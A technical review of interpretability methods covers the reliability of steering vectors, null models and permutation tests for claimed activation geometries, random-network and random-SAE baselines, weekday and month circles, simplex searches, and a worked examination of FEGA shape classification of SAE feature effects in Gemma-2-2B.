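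A plot of directional agreement against magnitude gives the most information. Each point shows one context, with the cosine between its effect and the average direction of all the other effects on the vertical axis. The average excludes the context's own effect because a very large effect would otherwise be compared mostly with itself. If the noise has length 1 and is the only source of disagreement, effects with measured lengths of 1.1, 2 and 5 should have cosines of about 0.42, 0.87 and 0.98 with the true direction. Long effects well below this curve suggest real differences between contexts, and short effects well above it suggest a shared offset.

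### Evidence from steering

Steering experiments, which add a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour, show how much variation across contexts matters. In a common method, contrastive activation addition, researchers record activations for an answer that shows the behaviour and for one that doesn't, then average the differences over many questions. They add a multiple of this average, called the steering vector, to the model's activations as it processes new inputs. Because the added vector is the same for every input, any variation in its effect comes from how the model processes the vector in different contexts.

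Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to study this variation input by input, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They steered Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 on 40 multiple-choice datasets, and measured the logit of the desired answer minus that of the other answer. Steerability is the slope of this difference against steering strength. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs had a negative slope, so steering pushed the model away from the desired answer on those inputs.

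A vector with no effect would also produce negative slopes about half of the time if the measurement were noisy. But in some of these datasets the slopes formed two separate clusters, which noise around zero would not explain. In many datasets, much of the variation depended on whether the desired answer was labelled A or B, or Yes or No, although Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the training data. They also divided a vector's steerability by that of a reference vector. This ratio was unstable, so they dropped cases where the reference was below 0.25 because the result was probably noise.

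Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, asked whether the training activations could predict these failures. They studied 36 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat, using 250 training and 500 test samples per dataset, and built steering vectors from seven prompt types. Vectors from every prompt type moved the logits in the desired direction on average, but the logits moved the wrong way for about a third of all samples. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

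Their measure of directional agreement is the mean cosine between the individual activation differences and the steering vector. Datasets with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer samples that moved the wrong way. Part of the first correlation is built into the method, though. If $\delta_i$ is the activation difference for training pair $i$ and $s$ is their average, then

$$\lVert s\rVert = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert\delta_i\rVert\cos(\delta_i, s)$$

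Differences that agree in direction produce a longer steering vector, and Braun and colleagues added each vector at its own length. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis on the same experiments, reports that the average difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. The length-weighted mean cosines were therefore about 0.5 and below 0.25. For differences of the same size, the vector added in the most steerable datasets was thus at least twice as long as in the least steerable ones. The correlation with wrong-way samples is better evidence, because lengthening a vector does not by itself reverse its effect.

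Braun found that the lengths of the activation differences had about the same coefficient of variation in steerable and unsteerable datasets, so that statistic would not have identified the unreliable steering vectors.

Adding instructions or worked examples to the training prompts made the activation differences agree much more in direction, but the resulting vectors did not steer better or more reliably. One plausible reason is that the instruction adds the same offset to every pair's difference. The comparison may also slightly favour one of the seven types of training prompt, because Braun tested all the vectors on plain prompts that most resembled that type. Directional agreement has only one value per dataset, so it can't predict which inputs within the dataset will move the wrong way.

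### What the 2026 studies add

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the test to six models and 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. Besides directional agreement, they measured a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups of activations:

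$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert s\rVert^2}{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma^+ + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma^-}$$

Across combinations of dataset and layer, the measure's correlation with steerability was 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model, compared with 0.63 to 0.82 for directional agreement. Over all models, its correlation was 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer, while the correlation for directional agreement was 0.65 after controlling for the dataset and 0.68 after controlling for the layer. In synthetic data with a known feature direction, both measures had rank correlations of about 0.9 with how well the steering vector recovered that direction. However, Bhattarai and Alhanai measured steerability as the slope of the average response, so their results don't show whether either measure predicts reliability on individual inputs.

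The size of an activation difference seems, on its own, to be a poor guide to its effect on the output. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) scored model-generated text for 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between the score and the size of the activation difference. A consistent direction inside the model may also have no effect on the output. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), steering had no effect for concepts that were present in the activations but not aligned with the directions the model uses to produce its output.

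The effect of a steering vector can depend on which answer the model already gave more probability. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) tested a fixed vector, built to favour correct answers, on Gemma-3-4B. Between the correct and incorrect answers, steering gave more help to whichever had the higher probability beforehand. An average over questions where the correct answer started ahead and questions where the incorrect one did could therefore be near zero, even though the vector had a clear effect in each group.

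In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at standard strengths. Increasing the strength didn't solve this. A multiplier of 8 almost always shifted the logits, but the model's text often became incoherent or went off topic.

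## Testing a claimed shape against null models and interventions

Suppose an analyst has filtered and rescaled a feature's effects carefully, and the plot shows a ring. The analyst could then make three claims, each stronger than the last. The first is that the sampled effects form a ring, which a null model can support. The second is that the feature also produces a ring in contexts outside the sample, which requires testing new contexts. The third is that the network uses the ring, so that moving an activation around it changes the output as the ring predicts. Testing this claim requires an intervention.

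### Choosing a null model

A null model lacks the claimed structure but passes through the same analysis. Different nulls rule out different explanations:

| Null model | What it keeps | What a difference from it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | every point | positions are related to the labels |
| Random vectors with the same covariance | variances and correlations | the shape is more than a stretched cloud |
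| Another intervention of equal length | the size of the change | its direction matters too |
| SAE with random directions | architecture and training data | the learned directions matter |
| Network with random weights | architecture and inputs | training produced the result |

Seven weekdays can be arranged around a ring in $6!/2 = 360$ orders, if the starting point and direction don't matter. Days placed at random would therefore fall into calendar order about once in 360 times. For the twelve months, the chance is about 1 in 20 million.

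Calendar order alone doesn't show that points form a ring, because points scattered anywhere around a centre also have an order. Comparing the points with random vectors that have the same covariance tests for a hole in the middle. In a round, two-dimensional Gaussian cloud, 22% of points lie closer to the centre than half the root-mean-square radius. If 64 effects were drawn independently from such a cloud, the chance that none would lie that close is about one in nine million.

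Comparing a claimed shape with a null model is valid only if the null goes through the same filtering, normalisation and plotting as the data. Normalising two-dimensional vectors always puts them on a circle, so an analyst who normalises only the real effects will see a hole in their plot that is missing from the null's, whatever the feature does. The random unembeddings that critics used against Park and colleagues' simplices were informative because they went through the same whitening. If the filter keeps 14 real effects and 50 random ones, the analyst should also randomly sample 14 of the 50, because the participation ratio and similar statistics depend on the number of points.

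Rejecting a null model rules out only that model. For example, the test above would reject a Gaussian cloud just as firmly for two opposite clusters as for a ring, because both leave the centre empty.

### A permutation test, step by step

A permutation test for clusters with known labels goes as follows:

1. Fix the labels, the score and every processing step in advance. The score could be the mean cosine within groups minus the mean cosine between groups.
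2. Calculate the score for the real labels, $T_{\text{obs}}$.
3. Shuffle the labels among contexts that are interchangeable. If 20 sentence templates each appear with all seven days, shuffle the days within each template, so that every shuffled group still contains each template once.
4. Repeat every step that depends on the labels, such as choosing the plane that shows the groups best, and calculate the score again.
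5. Do this $B$ times and compare the results with $T_{\text{obs}}$:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

The ones added in the formula count the real labelling as one of the possible arrangements. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) uses the same formula to compare trained networks with random ones. The paper notes that the formula controls false positives for any $B$, and that $B$ only limits how small $p$ can get. The minimum is 0.048 for 20 shuffles and 0.0099 for 100.

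A label-shuffling test is valid only if the labels don't come from the data under test. Suppose an analyst splits 64 random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 into a high half and a low half. The two averages differ by about 1.6, while shuffling the labels gives differences with a standard deviation of only 0.25, so the split would look highly significant even though the data are noise. If an algorithm found the clusters, the analyst has to run the same algorithm on unclustered data, such as Gaussian vectors with the same covariance, and compare the scores.

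A claim that effects occupy a low-dimensional subspace has no labels to shuffle, but the analyst can shuffle each coordinate separately across contexts. This keeps the coordinate's values but breaks its correlations with the others. The analyst then compares how much variance the top few principal components capture with and without shuffling. In logit space this test is too easy to pass, because the output matrix correlates the logits even when the internal changes are pure noise. Control interventions are a better comparison there.

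The test also has to account for the search that came before it. At a 5% threshold, about 50 of 1,000 features with no structure will pass. Dividing the threshold by 1,000 solves this but requires at least 19,999 shuffles per feature, because $p$ can't get small enough with fewer. Another method needs far fewer shuffles. It repeats the whole search on each shuffled dataset and records only the best score. A feature in the original data passes if its score beats 95% of those best scores, and 100 shuffles are enough for a rough answer. The scores need a common scale. Otherwise, features with few contexts and noisy scores will have the best score in nearly every shuffled dataset.

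### Networks with random weights

The dead salmon in the title comes from a 2009 experiment. Researchers put the fish in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because they had not corrected for the number of voxels, they found some whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs.

Méloux and colleagues did something similar with BERT, a language model, after giving it random weights. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, averaged the activations over each sentence, and correlated each layer's principal components with whether the review was positive. Several components had $p < 0.05$, which at this sample size requires a correlation of only 0.11 and happens by chance in one test in 20. Méloux and colleagues deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and they expect that doing so would remove these results. Without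 that correction, an analyst who plotted two of the significant components would appear to have found "sentiment directions" in an untrained network.

A linear probe trained to read sentiment from the random network's activations also beat chance on held-out sentences, and this result remains after correcting for multiple tests. The effect is real, because random layers still pass on information about which words are in the input, and words like "awful" indicate sentiment. Chance is therefore the wrong baseline for a claim about what the network has learned.

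They therefore compared probes on trained BERT with probes on 100 randomly initialised copies, using 1,000 sentences. Probes on every trained layer performed far above chance, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, only those on the middle layers were distinguishable. To test probes for the coordinates of places in Pythia-160M, they kept the trained token embeddings and randomised the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Random layers reduced this to 38%, while trained layers raised it slightly, and the difference between the two was clear by the last layers.

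The sentiment result comes from averaged activations and a linear probe, and the gap between the trained and random networks grew in the later layers. It therefore doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment, and a test that finds no difference may just lack statistical power.

Méloux and colleagues distinguish four ways in which an explanation can fail. In the case of a ring, they would be:

| Failure | Example |
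|---|---|
| Estimation error | another sample gives no ring, or the analyst tried 1,000 features without correcting |
| Misspecification | even the best-fitting ring fits badly |
| Non-identifiability | a ring and seven separate clusters fit equally well |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | a probe can read the day from the ring, and the analyst concludes that the network uses it |

The random BERT example combines estimation error with a mismatch. Null models help with both, but they can't be used to distinguish between two shapes that fit the same data. Distinguishing them requires measurements for which the two shapes predict different results, and these often require new interventions.

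### Dictionaries with random directions

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a similar problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). In many settings, these SAEs scored about as well on reconstruction and automated interpretability as SAEs for the trained models.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE instead. They compared fully trained SAEs, mainly on Gemma-2-2B, with versions whose encoder or decoder stayed at or near its random starting values.

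| Measure | Partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, as scored by a language model | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing (predicting a concept from single features) | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing (changing one fact and leaving others alone) | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The closest matches mostly come from a "soft-frozen" decoder, in which each direction can move during training but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start. This constraint is loose, because a unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its start can still have a component of length $\sqrt{1-0.8^2} = 0.6$ along any perpendicular direction. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of 0.02, so a soft-frozen direction can have a cosine with a real feature about 30 times higher than chance.

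Completely freezing the decoder clearly worsened results on some measures. Causal editing scores fell to 0.57–0.62, and in one SAE design explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58, compared with 0.79 for the soft-frozen version. Sparse probing scores barely fell. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance, which is another instance of the search problem.

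The scores therefore don't show that an SAE has found the network's own features. Korznikov and colleagues also demonstrated this on synthetic data with 3,200 known features whose frequencies varied widely. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and nearly all of those were among the most frequent.

These results don't show that SAE features are meaningless, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods rather than of SAEs themselves. The scores are also averages over many features, so they give little evidence about any particular one. To test a claim about one shape, the analyst can repeat the analysis with a frozen dictionary. If the ring appears again, it is a property of the activations, and the learned dictionary wasn't needed to find it.

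### Shapes that come from the plot

Principal component analysis (PCA) can make separate clusters look like a continuous ring. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, collected web excerpts that end in the name of a weekday and projected Llama-3.1-8B's activations for that word onto the plane of the weekday ring. Activations for the same day scattered by 0.65 times the ring's radius, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 times the radius apart, so the gaps between days looked filled.

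They then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, leaving seven distinct clusters. The text before the last word had shifted all seven days together, which looked like movement around the ring in the projection. Subtracting the average forces the seven vectors to sum to zero but doesn't give them the same orientation in every excerpt, so the clusters are not an artefact of the subtraction.

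PCA can also turn a simple sequence into an arch. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the principal components of word embeddings for items in a sequence, such as historical years, whose association in text falls exponentially with their distance. Let $x$ run from −1 for the first year to 1 for the last. If the association falls off slowly, the first two components are approximately proportional to

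$$u_1 = \sin(\pi x/2), \qquad u_2 = \cos(\pi x) = 1 - 2u_1^2$$

The points lie on a parabola, with the middle years at one end of the second component and the earliest and latest years at the other. Time is the only variable, and the second component is a function of the first, though an analyst could easily mistake it for a separate property of the middle years.

Looking at only two components can also hide structure. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), the representations of the months form a circle in two dimensions but also rise and fall along a third.

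UMAP, another popular way to draw high-dimensional data in two dimensions, carries out a normalisation of its own. It gives each of a point's $k$ nearest neighbours a weight

$$w_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_{ij}-\rho_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance and $\rho_i$ the distance to the nearest neighbour. It then sets $\sigma_i$ so that the weights add up to $\log_2 k$. With three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, the weights are 1, 0.41 and 0.17. With neighbours at 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, they are exactly the same. A tight knot of rounding errors can therefore become an island as large as a cluster of real effects, even if the analyst never divided anything by its length.

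The neighbourhoods in a UMAP plot are more trustworthy than the sizes of its clusters or the gaps between them. One plot in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* groups words about science together, with smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. We can reasonably conclude that medical words are near other medical words. We would need to measure distances in the original space to tell whether medicine is as compact as astronomy, or how far science is from everything else.

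### The day and month circles

The best-known shapes in language models are the circles of days and months that Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found with SAEs. They wanted to show that these were truly two-dimensional features and not pairs of simpler ones. A feature is reducible, in their definition, if some rotation and shift splits it into independent parts, like latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, like breeds of dog. They measure the two cases with

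$$S = \min_{\text{rotations}} I(a;b), \qquad M_\epsilon = \max_{v,c}\; P\!\left(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f+c)^2]}\right)$$

The separability index $S$ is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations, so a value near zero means the feature splits into independent parts. The mixture index $M_\epsilon$ is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line. A circular feature should have a high $S$ and a low $M_\epsilon$.

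Engels and colleagues grouped the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE into 1,000 clusters, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time, and scored the projections onto successive pairs of principal components by combining two indices. The clusters for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. When the indices were combined another way, they ranked 8th, 105th and 12th. These ranks are good evidence that the circles are unusual, but they are not p-values, because some cluster would rank ninth even if none had any structure.

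The indices are also poor tests of whether a ring is continuous. With the band width that Engels and colleagues used ($\epsilon = 0.1$), the mixture index is about 0.22 for a perfect continuous ring and 0.29 for seven equally spaced points.

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use a circular representation of weekdays by asking questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On similar questions about months, they answered 125 and 143 of 144 correctly. The researchers fitted a circle to the top five principal components of the activations for the starting day. They then moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the whole layer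 did. The angle on the circle therefore carries enough information about the starting day for the model to do the task. Because the intervention also removed any backup copies of that information, it doesn't show that the model normally relies on the circle alone.

Engels and colleagues also reported that Mistral places "very early on Monday" slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the ring represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift with clock times in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

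Gupta and colleagues tested whether the shift matters by giving the model prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moving the activation for the day up to halfway towards its neighbour. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A random perpendicular change of the same length had about as little effect. The model does represent the time of day, but along a direction outside the ring that separates late from early times. An equally long change along that direction moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

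Uncertainty about the day doesn't fill the gaps between days either. With prompts like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre as the prompt became less certain. The mean over all the prompts would have been between the days, where there were few individual activations.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays are seven discrete states arranged in a circle. When they moved around the ring in layer 2 at constant speed, the output changed little near each day and quickly in between, which supports this conclusion. An earlier study had found smooth changes, but it intervened close to the output, where the later layers have little chance to sharpen them. The stepped pattern is weaker evidence than the missing time of day, because the logits of the weekday names account for part of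 it and researchers don't yet know what causes the stable regions. Weekdays are also discrete to begin with, so colours or temperatures may behave differently.

### Why a real shape can go unused

GPT-2 has the day and month circles too, but they don't enable it to do the arithmetic. It answered only 8 of the 49 day questions and 10 of the 144 month questions correctly, while guessing would get 7 and 12.

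A model can do arithmetic on months without using a circular representation to do it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B works out what month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February, rather than rotating halfway around the month circle, as one might guess.

The clearest evidence is an activation patch from the month question into a plain addition problem. The patched model tended to answer 14, the sum, whereas a patch from a model that had already worked out the month should carry over a 2 or the word "February". Similarly, questions whose sums are 9 and 21 gave different numbers, although both lead to September. The patch produced the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were too large by exactly 100.

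The timing fits as well, since the model combines the two inputs at the last token in layer 18, but a circle for the answer appears at that token only in layers 22 to 25. In layer 18, Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's total, that do most of the adding. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. These neurons use circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than 7 or 12.

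This is consistent with the interventions of Engels and colleagues, who changed the circle at the token for the starting day. The circle can encode the starting day or month even if the addition happens elsewhere. Feucht and colleagues tested only one model and only forward addition, so the circle may be involved more directly in other models or questions. They also had to amplify the number circles tenfold when steering them, which suggests that other signals contribute to the answer.

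If the circle isn't there for arithmetic, something else must produce it. Karkada and colleagues trace it to language statistics. Word embedding models learn roughly the matrix

$$M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is how often words $i$ and $j$ appear near each other and $P_i$ is how often word $i$ appears at all. For months, this association depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. January is to February as June is to July, so each row of the matrix is the previous row moved along by one. The principal components of any such matrix are sine and cosine waves. If $x$ goes from −1 to 1 over the year, the embedding of a month is proportional to

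$$\left(a_1\cos\pi x,\; a_1\sin\pi x,\; a_2\cos 2\pi x,\; a_2\sin 2\pi x,\;\dots\right), \qquad a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the distance over which the association fades. The first pair of coordinates is a circle. It has the largest amplitude, so it dominates a two-dimensional plot, but it holds only about 60% of the variance at most. The rest is in the faster waves, which explains the undulation in the third component.

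The circle of months remains even when Karkada and colleagues delete every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics, because the months also appear near seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach". Much of the vocabulary collectively produces the circle.

Word embeddings contain a circle even though they have no later layers that could use it. We should therefore expect training on text to produce a circle in a language model's activations, whether or not the model computes with it. Comparing the model with a random network won't show whether the model uses the circle, because training produces the circle either way. A word embedding trained on the same text is a better null for the claim that a shape reflects the model's computation.

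### A search for simplices

If a model tracks the probabilities of several hidden states, those probabilities correspond to a point in a simplex. For three states, the simplex is a triangle, with certainty at the corners and mixtures in the interior. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for such triangles, and for tetrahedra, in Gemma-2-9B.

Levinson grouped the 16,384 directions of a sparse autoencoder into 512 clusters and, separately, into 768. A small neural network fitted simplices to each cluster's contribution to the activations, and 13 clusters passed the screen. As a positive control, Levinson applied the same method to a small transformer whose training data came from five hidden processes. The method partially recovered all five, explaining 61% of the variance on average.

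The fitting procedure returns a simplex for any data, so the negative controls matter more. Levinson divided the features at random into groups of the same sizes and put them through the same screen. Three random groups passed, compared with 13 real ones. If both kinds were equally likely to pass, a split at least this favourable to the real groups would happen about 1% of the time. The clustering has probably found something, but since three random groups passed, a few of the 13 could also be spurious.

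A group of features can also tile a triangle, each active in its own region, without representing any mixture. Levinson tests for this by checking whether position in the simplex predicts the next token's log-probability better than the best single feature does. Five of the 13 real clusters passed, either near the corners or in the interior, and none of the three random clusters did.

Levinson calls this the central result, but it is weaker than it looks. If the five passes had been assigned to the 16 clusters at random, all three random clusters would have failed 29% of the time. The p-values within clusters, some below $10^{-15}$, treat 50 tokens as independent although they share the same text samples. Two of the random clusters have 51 and 47 features, more than any real cluster, which gives their best single feature an advantage because it is chosen from more candidates. A position in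 a triangle consists of two numbers computed from all the features, so it can outperform a single feature just by pooling information. The best pair of features would be a fairer comparison.

Another test steered the model towards a corner and checked whether the generated text matched that corner's description. It separated real clusters from random ones even less. The three random clusters scored 0.15 to 0.36, and the eight real clusters that qualified scored 0.12 to 0.42. Only one real cluster beat the best random one, and a real cluster would score highest 73% of the time by chance alone.

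That cluster seems to represent grammatical person, and it also passed the prediction test near the corners. It failed in the interior, where it explained none of the variance on average, compared with 9% for the best single feature. A simplex differs from a set of separate categories in its interior, so the cluster with the best causal evidence lacks evidence that it represents mixtures. Levinson presents the findings as preliminary and argues that confirming them will require datasets where researchers can reliably label each text's expected position in the simplex.

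## A complete analysis examined: SAE feature effects in Gemma-2-2B

Hoang and colleagues ablated thousands of SAE features in the language model Gemma-2-2B, discarded the zero effects, divided each remaining effect by its length and sorted the resulting effect clouds by shape. Their main conclusions were that few features push the output in one consistent direction, and that features tied to facts have low-dimensional effects more often than features that carry out operations on the prompt. They published all their thresholds, so we can calculate how their method would classify pure noise.

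### Choosing the features

The features come from three SAEs that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) released with *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs. Each SAE has 65,536 features and reads the activations after layer 12. The ReLU SAE has the standard design, and the TopK SAE keeps only the largest feature activations. The third, Matryoshka Batch TopK, has nested dictionaries, so a small first group of features has to reconstruct the layer's activations reasonably well without the others. Karvonen and colleagues trained each type at six sparsity levels, aiming for 20 to 640 active features per token. Hoang and colleagues used one SAE of each type, so a difference between types may partly reflect the sparsity level.

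They studied the features on five tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Literal Sequence Copying | find an earlier copy of a random word sequence and output the word that followed it | pointer-like |
| Word Content | output the label that the prompt attaches to certain trigger words | pointer-like |
| PrOntoQA | apply a rule about invented words, such as "every storpist is a stopin" | pointer-like |
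| Token Translation | translate a word after seeing a few examples | mixed |
| RAVEL | name the country of a city | value-like |

A value-like feature is tied to fixed information, such as the fact that Paris is in France. A pointer-like feature supports an operation, such as copying, that takes its content from the prompt.

For each of the first four tasks, Hoang and colleagues collected 50,000 prompts that the model answers correctly, grouped into 1,000 families whose prompts share a template or a set of examples. They kept features that were active at the last token in at least 90% of all prompts, and in at least 90% of the prompts in at least 90% of the families. This gave 239 pointer-like features, including those from the mixed translation task, with some features counted more than once. In the TopK SAE, for example, the reported overlap implies that four of the five copying features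 are also among the nine Word Content features.

The analysis used the RAVEL test from SAEBench to find value-like features. The test trains a mask that selects which feature values to copy from a prompt about Tokyo into a prompt about Paris. A good mask makes the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the city's language. The masks selected 12,900 features in the ReLU SAE, 2,828 in the TopK SAE and 3,654 in the Matryoshka SAE.

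The 12,900 features are a fifth of the ReLU dictionary, and they probably don't all carry information about countries. Many hardly ever fire on the task. The masks started from 5,000 records, yet 40% to 59% of the selected features, depending on the SAE, had too few usable contexts to analyse.

The selection may also vary from run to run. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran RAVEL with five random seeds on another SAE of the same size at the same layer. The overall score barely changed, but the score for changing the target attribute had a standard deviation of 0.019. Two single runs would need to differ by about 0.075 on that score for the difference to be reliable. The selection can vary even when the score is stable, because different masks can score equally well.

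### From effects to a table of cosines

For each feature, Hoang and colleagues used at most 64 contexts in which it was active. They compared the ablated reconstruction with the full one and recorded the change $\delta$ in the final activation, just before the output matrix $W_U$. Their method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA), then computes the cosine between every pair of logit effects, using the earlier shortcut with $G = W_U^\top W_U$:

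$$K_{ik} = \frac{\delta_i^\top G\,\delta_k}{m_i m_k}$$

Here $m_i$ is the length of effect $i$ in logit space. The table of cosines, $K$, is called the kernel. It has one row and one column per context, and all but one of the shape tests need nothing else. (The test for several groups of directions uses the full logit vectors.)

Hoang and colleagues checked this shortcut against explicit logit vectors for eight features, and the cosines agreed to within 0.0000001. This confirms the algebra, but it could not have revealed rounding error because both calculations started from the same bfloat16 outputs.

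Two details affect what the cosines mean. Gemma-2 compresses large logits before converting them into probabilities, but FEGA measures the uncompressed logits. In the same check, the compressed and uncompressed effects differed by up to 1.44. FEGA also doesn't centre the logits, so a uniform shift adds to an effect's length and to its agreement with other effects. The analyst can easily remove the shift by replacing $G$ with $G - V\mu\mu^\top$, where $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $\mu$ is the average row of $W_U$.

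### Five shapes, tested in order

FEGA tests for the most specific shape first and keeps the first one that fits.

The first shape is a directed ray, where all the effects point the same way. Ray concentration is the mean cosine over all pairs of different contexts. If $v_i$ is an effect divided by its length and $n$ is the number of contexts, it is

$$C_{\text{ray}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq k}K_{ik} = \frac{\left\lVert\sum_i v_i\right\rVert^2 - n}{n(n-1)}$$

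A ray must have a concentration of at least 0.80. By the earlier formula for two noisy effects, a feature whose true effect never changes reaches 0.80 only if that effect is at least twice as long as the noise.

The second shape is an axis, where the effects lie along one line but point in both directions. One dimension must account for at least 80% of the squared length of the normalised effects, and each direction must include at least 15% of the contexts.

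The third is a mixture of up to four groups of directions. Each group must hold at least 10% of the fitted probability and have an internal mean cosine of at least 0.70. Splitting the cloud must raise the mean cosine by at least 0.10, and the groups must largely reappear when FEGA refits them to subsets of the contexts.

The fourth is a subspace of 2, 3, 4 or 8 dimensions. Let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ be the eigenvalues of $K$, which show how much squared length lies along each principal direction. Subspace sufficiency is the share in the first $k$ directions:

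$$S^{(k)} = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k}\lambda_l}{\sum_l\lambda_l}$$

A subspace label requires $S^{(k)} \ge 0.90$, and the next eigenvalue, $\lambda_{k+1}$, may be at most 60% of $\lambda_k$. Two more thresholds check that the cloud really uses the $k$ dimensions:

| Dimensions | Smallest share for the last dimension | Smallest participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 5% | 2.3 |
| 4 | 3% | 3.0 |
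| 8 | 1% | 5.0 |

For example, eigenvalue shares of 0.50, 0.45, 0.03 and 0.02 count as a plane. Shares of 0.91, 0.08 and 0.01 also put more than 90% in two dimensions, but their participation ratio is only 1.2, so the cloud is close to a line.

The last test subtracts the average direction and asks whether the remaining variation has two to four dimensions. These must hold 80% of the variation, and the variation must be at least 10% of the original squared length. The 10% rule turns out to be redundant. The share left after subtracting the average is

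$$E_{\text{res}} = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)(1 - C_{\text{ray}})$$

For a cloud of eight or more contexts with a ray concentration below 0.80, this is always more than 17%.

If no shape passes, FEGA checks for a looser match. It labels a cloud "unresolved high-dimensional or diffuse" only if there is positive evidence of a broad spread, and labels clouds that match nothing "undefined".

### The evidence gates

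Hoang and colleagues point out that normalisation can make small or rare effects look organised, so they added evidence gates to FEGA. It requires at least eight non-zero effects before it tests for a shape, because a smaller sample could take almost any shape by chance.

To guard against rare effects, it also rejects any feature that had zero effect in more than 30% of its contexts. This gate would reject the feature from the earlier example, which changed the output in only 14 of 64 contexts.

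The warning flag for lengths with a coefficient of variation above 1.00 doesn't change the label.

FEGA runs a resampling check on axes and subspaces with at least 32 contexts. It draws 20 random subsets, each containing three quarters of the contexts, and for each one measures the largest angle between the subset's subspace and the one from the full cloud. The check passes if the 90th percentile of these angles is at most 30° for one or two dimensions and 35° for more. A failure lowers the confidence in the label but does not change the label.

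The subsets overlap heavily with the full cloud, and this overlap causes some of the agreement. Suppose 64 noise effects are all at right angles to one another. The average direction of any 48 of them and the average direction of all 64 then have a cosine of $\sqrt{48/64} = 0.87$, which is an angle of 30°. Such noise would fail the earlier tests for rays and axes before reaching this check. Still, comparing two separate halves of the contexts would avoid the overlap.

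### The published results

| | Pointer-like, all SAEs | Value-like, ReLU | Value-like, TopK | Value-like, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 239 | 12,900 | 2,828 | 3,654 |
| Excluded for too little evidence | 0 | 5,185 | 1,661 | 1,904 |
| Undefined | 159 | 4,760 | 441 | 759 |
| Diffuse | 74 | 1,860 | 277 | 452 |
| Low-dimensional | 3 | 1,078 | 424 | 530 |
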